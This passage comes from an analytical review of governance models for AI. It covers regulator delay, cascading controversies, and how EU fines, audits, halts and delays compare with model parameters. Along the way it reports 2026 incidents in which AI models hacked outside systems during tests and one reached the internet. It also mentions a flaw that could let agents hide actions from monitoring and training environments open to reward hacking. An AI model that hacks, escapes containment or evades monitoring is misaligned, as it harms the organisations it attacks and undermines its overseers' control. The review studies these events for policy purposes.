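This equilibrium is stable if the regulator responds without delay. A delay lets rule-breaking spread while the regulator is looking at old figures that show less of it, and the crackdown then arrives after many agents have already stopped. Itkin proves that the equilibrium loses stability at a critical delay, beyond which x cycles within bounds. The cycles are small just past the critical delay and grow as the delay lengthens. The penalty model can't produce such cycles, because its variables always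 move in a direction that increases a single score.

The critical delay is 0.47 in this example. It depends on sharpness, or how abruptly the regulator switches from tolerance to punishment. Doubling the sharpness cuts the critical delay to 0.25, and halving the sharpness raises it to 0.88. As in the capacity model, a more forceful response has to be faster. But here a gentle enough response can tolerate any delay, because rule-breaking does not tend to grow by itself once punishment offsets the gain. The absolute limit of 1/r therefore applies to regulators of technologies that keep accelerating, not to all late regulators.

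Itkin also simulated 240 agents on a network, with three ways of making decisions. He called a run a "runaway" if the share of the most radical agents exceeded 40% at any point in the second half of the run.

- Agents with fixed habits never produced a runaway, whatever the delay.
- Agents who reacted only to the latest alarm level were stable without a delay. Once the delay reached eight steps, 96% of runs were runaways.
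- Agents who learned from past rewards and punishments produced runaways in 66% of runs at a delay of 20 steps.

The learners did better than the purely reactive agents because they remembered earlier crackdowns, so quiet periods tempted them less. Even without a delay, however, fewer than half of their runs were stable, a smaller share than for the reactive agents. Delay is a serious problem if AI developers time their risks to the regulator's attention, but it matters much less if they mostly follow habits. Itkin's simulation can't show which description fits them.

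### Controversies that trigger controversies

In the AI Safety Camp model, incidents occur steadily, at a rate that grows with capability. But one scandal can prompt others, as journalists look for similar cases and users recognise their own experience. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* models this process together with public trust in the institutions that use AI for decisions about welfare, policing or planning.

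The full model has many people who influence one another through a network. If everyone is alike, it reduces to three equations, in which P is trust, S is the intensity of controversy and H is the memory of past events:

next P = aP + (1 − a)P₀ − bS

next H = γH + αP + βS

next S = μ + next H

In the first equation, people take a share a of their trust from those around them and the rest from their original attitude, P₀. Controversy reduces trust at a rate b. In the second, memory keeps a share γ of its previous value, and present controversy and trust add to it at rates β and α. Trust is included on the reasoning that failures attract more attention when people expected the system to work. In the third, μ is the controversy that arises spontaneously at each step.

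If we leave trust aside, each controversy causes β more in the next step, βγ in the one after, then βγ², and so on, for a total of β/(1 − γ). As with an infection, controversy dies out if this total is below 1, that is, if β + γ is below 1.

With trust included, the exact condition is that the spectral radius, the factor that eventually multiplies a disturbance at each step, is below 1. The next table gives the spectral radius for typical values from the paper's experiments (a = 0.65, b = 0.03, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.5).

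| β | Further controversies per controversy | Spectral radius | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.79 | Halves in 3 steps |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.89 | Halves in 6 steps |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 | Halves in 48 steps |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.10 | Doubles in 7.5 steps |

The threshold is close to β = 0.5, as it is in the paper's simulations of several people. Original trust, P₀, does not appear in the condition, so a public with high trust can be close to collapse, and one with low trust can recover quickly from every scandal. The paper concludes that the system crosses the threshold because events tend to trigger further events, not because of the level of trust.

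The second half of that conclusion follows from the equations being linear. In any linear model, whether disturbances fade does not depend on the levels from which they start. If people with little trust reacted more strongly to each new scandal, b would depend on P, and low trust could cause a collapse. The paper acknowledges that linear equations leave out such tipping points. Nobody has yet fitted the model's parameters to data.

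The sign of α also matters. When α is positive, trust attracts attention to failures, so a fall in trust reduces later controversy and dampens disturbances. It seems at least as plausible that distrust increases controversy, which would make α negative. The sign makes little difference when the links between trust and controversy are as weak as in the table. With stronger links (b = 0.1 and α = 0.5) and β = 0.4, a disturbance fades by about 20% per step, in cycles of about 27 steps. If α is −0.5 instead, the disturbance grows by 3% per step, even though β + γ is still only 0.9.

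The model has no regulator, but it can be used to distinguish two kinds of policy. The first kind prevents some spontaneous controversies, which lowers μ and the usual level of controversy but doesn't speed up the public's recovery from a shock. Recovery is faster only under the second kind, which changes one of the rates. For example, prompt investigation could lower β by stopping one scandal from leading to the next. According to the paper, assigning a real policy to either group requires evidence from outside the model.

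Network structure made little difference to recovery in the simulations. An echo chamber, in which two groups mostly listened to their own members, had nearly the same stability threshold as a random network, but it left a lasting gap in trust between the groups that was about ten times as large. The paper claims this small effect on recovery only for cases where memory and self-triggering dominate.

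### How long regulators take

The delay T combines several delays that have different causes. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, distinguishes three in an article about robots that use general AI models:

- Observational lag is the time before a change and its effects become reliably visible.
- Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response, such as an enforceable obligation or a formal review. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count.
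- Distributive lag is the time before support reaches the workers or regions that the change has harmed.

The first two lags together correspond most closely to T in the capacity model. Liu suggests how to measure all three lags but doesn't measure them, so the argument that they are dangerously long is still a forecast. The argument builds on two older ideas. The "pacing problem" is the growing gap between fast technological change and slow legal change. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its effects, and hard to control once they are visible. The disadvantage of starting late in the capacity model is a simple version of the second half of that dilemma.

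The European Union's AI Act shows how long the last stage alone can take. The Union adopted the Act on 13 June 2024, and it has applied generally since 2 August 2026. But under a 2026 amendment, the main obligations for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those dates are about 3.5 and 4.1 years after adoption, not counting the time spent noticing the problem and negotiating the law. In the capacity model, a delay of 3.5 years would be tolerable only if the unrestrained gap took more than about 2.4 years to double.

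That comparison is rough because the Act was not a response to one incident, and because lawmakers give companies time to prepare before rules apply. Companies may also change their behaviour before a law takes effect, which shortens the real delay. One law is also not enough to estimate a typical value for T.

Sometimes regulators never learn that an event has happened. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that countries without a general AI law often rely on reporting duties written for other purposes. Under these duties, even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported unless it also involves something like a leak of personal data, a service outage or a suspicious transaction. None of the surveyed rules requires anyone to report a near miss.

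Laws don't necessarily fill each other's gaps. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) checked 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 against nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, its data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk. The same incidents tended to fall outside more than one of the three.

Missing signals and late signals have different effects in the capacity model. If regulators see only 60% of the gap, k falls from 1 to 0.6, and capacity levels off at 6 instead of 2. If they see less than half, k falls below r and capacity never levels off. But a weaker response can tolerate a longer delay: at 60%, the limit rises from 1.21 to 1.77 years. Better incident reporting would hold capacity lower, but it would also make a slow regulator more likely to overshoot.

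Deciding on the response in advance can shorten institutional lag. Liu gives the example of warehouses, with illustrative figures: a review might start automatically if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. An automatic trigger saves time, but it also makes the response more abrupt, and in Itkin's model less delay is tolerable when the response is more abrupt. A trigger that starts a review is safer in this respect than one that immediately imposes a heavy penalty.

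Delay can also defeat a rule when there are no swings. The pause agreement that Gan models lasts 18.9 months only if the leader can act as soon as it discovers a violation. In that case, the agreement ends when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. If acting takes two months, the agreement ends when the catch-up time falls below 8.9 months, which happens at about month 11, or about eight months sooner.

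## Matching model terms to real rules and data

Regulators impose fines, order halts, commission audits and write laws that apply from a certain date. They cannot directly set a model parameter such as g to 0.1, so anyone using these models to judge a real rule has to decide which parameter the rule changes, and by how much.

### Fines

In the models of competing developers, a sanction lowers the payoff of a company that skips safety work. The closest real equivalent is a fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

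A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If a breach has a 10% chance of being fined, the expected fine is at most €30 million, or 0.3% of turnover. A breach that earns the company more than the expected fine is profitable on average. To deter a breach worth €100 million, the chance of a fine would have to be at least one in three, even if the Commission always imposed the maximum.

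The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, this maximum is 30% of turnover, so a 10% chance of paying it has an expected cost of 3% of turnover, ten times the share for the large company. For small companies, the ceiling therefore works like the fixed amount c in the one-variable example, while for large ones it works like the fixed fraction g.

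These sums are small compared with the sanctions needed in the race models. In the short race of Han and colleagues, if the speed advantage is 1.5, the risk of disaster is 60% and half the industry is safe, unsafe developers earn 0.45 on average and safe ones 0.25. A sanction would have to take away 44% of the unsafe payoff to make the two equal. A fine of 3% of turnover, even if it were certain to be imposed, falls far short of this. The comparison is rough because the payoff in the model is a share of a prize that may be worth many years of turnover, in which case the fine matters even less.

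In serious cases, the Commission can take the stronger step of restricting a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A developer that loses a market loses time as well as money, which is closer to the loss of speed that serves as a sanction in these mathematical models.

### From detection to a fine

The 10% in the example covers several steps. Someone has to notice the breach, the law has to apply to it, and the Commission has to establish that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission then sets the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

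The hacking incidents of summer 2026 show that detection may not lead to punishment. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The European Commission didn't have to detect the incidents because the companies disclosed them. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* explains that the Act exempts some research, although the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

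Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the law applies, a 60% chance of a fine if it does, and an average fine of a fifth of the maximum. For the company with a turnover of €10 billion, the expected cost is then 0.5 × 0.6 × €60 million, or €18 million. That is less than the €30 million in the first calculation, even though this one assumes that detection is certain.

By early December 2026, enforcement had not gone beyond requests for information. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 29 August, according to Mondaq, or 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received their replies on 24 November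 and had not imposed any sanction. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests.

This case therefore provides no fine from which to estimate a typical amount. The same enforcer, the European Commission, has fined companies under a related law, the Digital Services Act, which has a higher ceiling of 6% of turnover. Fakti.bg's *EC: Temu does not adequately check the safety of goods* mentions a €200 million fine on the shopping platform Temu in May 2026. One fine on an online shop is weak evidence of how the Commission would treat an AI laboratory.

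### Audits

An audit changes the chance of detection. If audits raise the chance of a fine from 10% to 40%, the expected cost of the breach rises from €30 million to €120 million. Quadrupling the maximum fine would raise it by the same amount.

Real audits have produced counts but no rates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a spring review flagged over 10% of the company's training environments (the tasks on which models practise) for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. The review also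 found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings. In a later account of the hacking incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

A detection rate is the number of faults found divided by the number that exist, and the second number is missing in each case. Two independent audits of the same system could provide an estimate. Suppose the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 25, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second audit found half of the faults that the first one found, so its detection rate is about 50%, and the system contains about 50 faults. If some faults are hard for every auditor to find, the two lists overlap too much and the method overestimates the detection rate. Planting known faults and counting how many an auditor finds avoids part of this problem if the planted faults resemble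 real ones.

### Halts

A halt or a compute limit is a hard constraint on a particular quantity, which may not be the one that a model tracks. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 over national security concerns. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* records that the order ended on 30 June.

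In a model with separate variables for capability and use, this order would cap use and leave capability free to grow. However, the German broadcaster DW reports that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have slowed research too. A pause in training sets the growth rate of capability to zero for a while, and a compute limit caps an input to that growth. A model that represents all three as a ceiling on A will be wrong about at least two of them.

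### Delays

The delay in the capacity model is the time between harm appearing and restraint taking effect. The table gives four intervals from European law that one might use for this delay.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment banning AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images enters into force, 27 July 2026 | Ban applies, 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Act enters into force, 1 August 2024 | Commission can enforce duties on general-purpose models, 2 August 2026 | 2 years |
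| Companies disclose the hacking incidents, July 2026 | Commission asks them about the incidents, October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Commission opens an investigation of Meta, April 2024 | Commission announces preliminary findings, 3 December 2026 | Over 2½ years |

The dates in the first row come from William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). For the second row, National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The delay was therefore one year for a provider that obeys any law in force and two years for one that complies only once the Commission can fine it. The last row concerns scam advertisements and the Digital Services Act. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) notes that Meta can still defend itself before a final decision.

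None of the four is the interval that the capacity model needs. The first two begin after lawmakers have acted. The third begins with an incident but ends with a letter. The fourth measures how long it takes to enforce an existing rule, which would add to the delay the model needs. A longer delay can turn a stable system into one that swings ever more widely, so the choice of interval could decide the model's result.

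### The pauses of August and September 2026

Companies also restrain themselves, sometimes much faster than regulation does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work, mostly reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

| Company | What stopped | How long | Trigger | Had it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by August | RL on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned RL run | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Hugging Face attack, and signs that a coming model, Astra, had critical hacking ability | Partly: the largest run was still on hold on 18 August |
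| Anthropic, August | Riskier RL on unreleased models, and tests of their hacking ability | Several weeks for RL | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Mostly: some RL was still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | RL on its most capable models, and internal use of them | 11 days | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Yes, on 1 October |

The first row is based on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the second on Anthropic's post, and the third on The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

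These cases don't determine a single value for governance strength, and the first pause alone is consistent with very different values. A complete stop for two weeks cuts growth by 100% while it lasts and by about 4% over a year. The pause was also only partial. OECD's incident database entry *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) describes OpenAI as having paused Astra's development, but OpenAI itself says that some Astra training and evaluations met its new security requirements, while many other workloads stayed paused.

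The effects would also be very hard to see. In the one-variable example with r = 0.5, A never grows faster than 0.125 a year, so an 11-day halt leaves it at most 0.004 lower than it would otherwise have been. No existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to detect that difference.

A longer pause would not solve the problem, because the companies chose when to stop. They may have picked a time when stopping did them little harm, or when they needed to repair their systems anyway. OpenAI also had two triggers within a few weeks, so its response to either one alone is unknown. A company might also respond differently next time. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them.

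To measure the effect of a pause, an analyst would need to compare the laboratory with a similar one that carried on as normal. Anthropic isn't a suitable comparison for OpenAI, because it paused at about the same time and began its own investigation in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The US order in June is slightly better evidence in one respect, because the company didn't choose the date. But the order was also brief, and it mainly restricted access.

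The pauses did yield some usable numbers. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. This resembles the share of compute that goes to safety in Gan's model, but it is a share of a smaller total, so it can't be used directly in the equations. OpenAI also has a stopping rule with a stated delay, which is rare outside a model. Its staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers a top-priority alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

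### Where the models get their numbers

The next table sets some of the values in published models beside the closest real observation.

| Quantity | Value in the model | Origin of the value | Closest observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of unsafe work (Bova and colleagues) | 60% under a good regulator | Illustrative | Counts of faults found, with no total |
| Delay before punishment (Itkin) | 0 to 20 steps | Illustrative, with no fixed length in days | Months to years, depending on the interval |
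| Yearly risk of extinction (Jones) | 1% | Made up, as Jones admits | None |
| Effect of a month's safety research (Gan) | Removes 8.3% of later hazard | Inferred from forecasters' opinions | None |
| Value of a year of life (Jones) | 6 years of consumption | American estimates | The estimates themselves |
| Loss of skill through delegation (Park and colleagues) | Three shared parameters | Fit to PISA scores | Internet adoption, in place of delegation |

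Illustrative values are enough to show that something can happen. Bova and colleagues don't need the true detection rate to show that a bounty can fail, but they would need it to say how large the payments to regulators should be.

Expert judgement is better than an arbitrary choice if the experts know something about the subject, but a whole result can then depend on a single opinion, as in Gan's feasibility sum. Forecasts from nine people who had read the same reports wouldn't count as nine independent measurements.

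The partial fits have a different weakness, which is that none of them estimates the strength of a rule. Park and colleagues fit the loss of skill, Jolakoski and colleagues calibrate machine and human abilities, and Jones uses data on income and the value of life. These data constrain the parts of the models that describe people and technology, but the governance terms are still the modeller's assumptions.

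### Precise numbers for vague concepts

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that putting a precise number on a poorly understood concept makes it look settled. Public grievance in the AI Safety Camp model is an obvious example. Its scale from 0 to 1 has no units, so nobody can check whether grievance rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in the way they could check whether a fine was €200 million.

WillPetillo and colleagues, who built that model, reply that being specific is different from being confident. While they worked in words, they missed some of their own assumptions. Once they had to write something a computer could calculate, they found more and more that they didn't know, and they went back to the research literature for details they couldn't fill in. Someone who disagrees with the result also has to look for the particular link that is wrong or missing, which is more useful than a general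 disagreement about regulation.

The example of the fine supports them, because a modeler who has to multiply by "the chance of detection" finds that it includes the scope of the law and the Commission's willingness to act. But the example also supports the critics. The expected fine of €30 million looks like a finding, although it depends on an invented 10% chance. A chance of 1% would give €3 million, and certainty would give €300 million.

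The reply works best for the people who build a model, because they struggle with each number. Their readers may see only a line on a graph. WillPetillo and colleagues designed their model mainly for activists and policymakers, who can adjust selected parameters with on-screen controls. The other parameters are documented, but users can change them only by editing the model itself. A policymaker who moves every visible control and gets the same answer might conclude that the answer is robust, when it depends on a parameter they couldn't adjust. Publishing a range for every parameter, and the resulting spread of outcomes, would answer the objection better than any defence of being specific.

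### Tests and data that would help

A sensitivity test varies the uncertain numbers and checks whether the conclusion changes. Suppose that for the company with a turnover of €10 billion, the chance of a fine lies between 2% and 50%, and the fine lies between 10% and 100% of the maximum. The expected cost then lies between €0.6 million and €150 million. If a breach is worth €200 million to the company, the fine doesn't deter it anywhere in these ranges, so narrowing either range with more research wouldn't change the conclusion.

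If the breach is worth €20 million to the company, the chance and size of the fine affect whether it is deterred, but only a test that varies both together shows this. Starting from the lowest values, raising the chance of a fine to 50% gives an expected cost of €15 million, and raising the fine to its maximum gives €6 million, so neither change alone deters the company. Raising both gives €150 million, which does. Many published tests change one parameter at a time and would miss this.

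If the formulas are in doubt, a modeller should change them as well as the parameters, repeating the analysis with at least one other plausible formula for each feedback that the conclusion relies on. Park and colleagues' threshold, for example, remained when the parameters changed but can disappear when the learning formula changes.

Regulatory delay is probably the easiest model term to measure. The OECD's database records the dates of incidents, and Digital Policy Alert records the dates of legal measures, so researchers could match the two and calculate how long governments take to respond. They would have to include incidents that never led to a rule, because counting only the successful responses would make regulators look faster than they are. They would also have to judge which incident prompted which law.

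The pauses lacked a comparison group, but a regulator could create one for inspections by choosing at random which laboratories to inspect first. Later differences between the inspected laboratories and those not yet inspected would be evidence of the effect of inspection. The estimate would be very uncertain for frontier laboratories because there are so few of them, so the method is better suited to the much larger number of companies that build products on those laboratories' models.

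The most useful data on the laboratories themselves would be the weekly shares of computing power that went to capability research, safety research and customers before, during and after a pause. Gan's equations use these shares. OpenAI and Anthropic presumably have the figures already, and if they published them, the model could use measured values where it now relies on an assumption.
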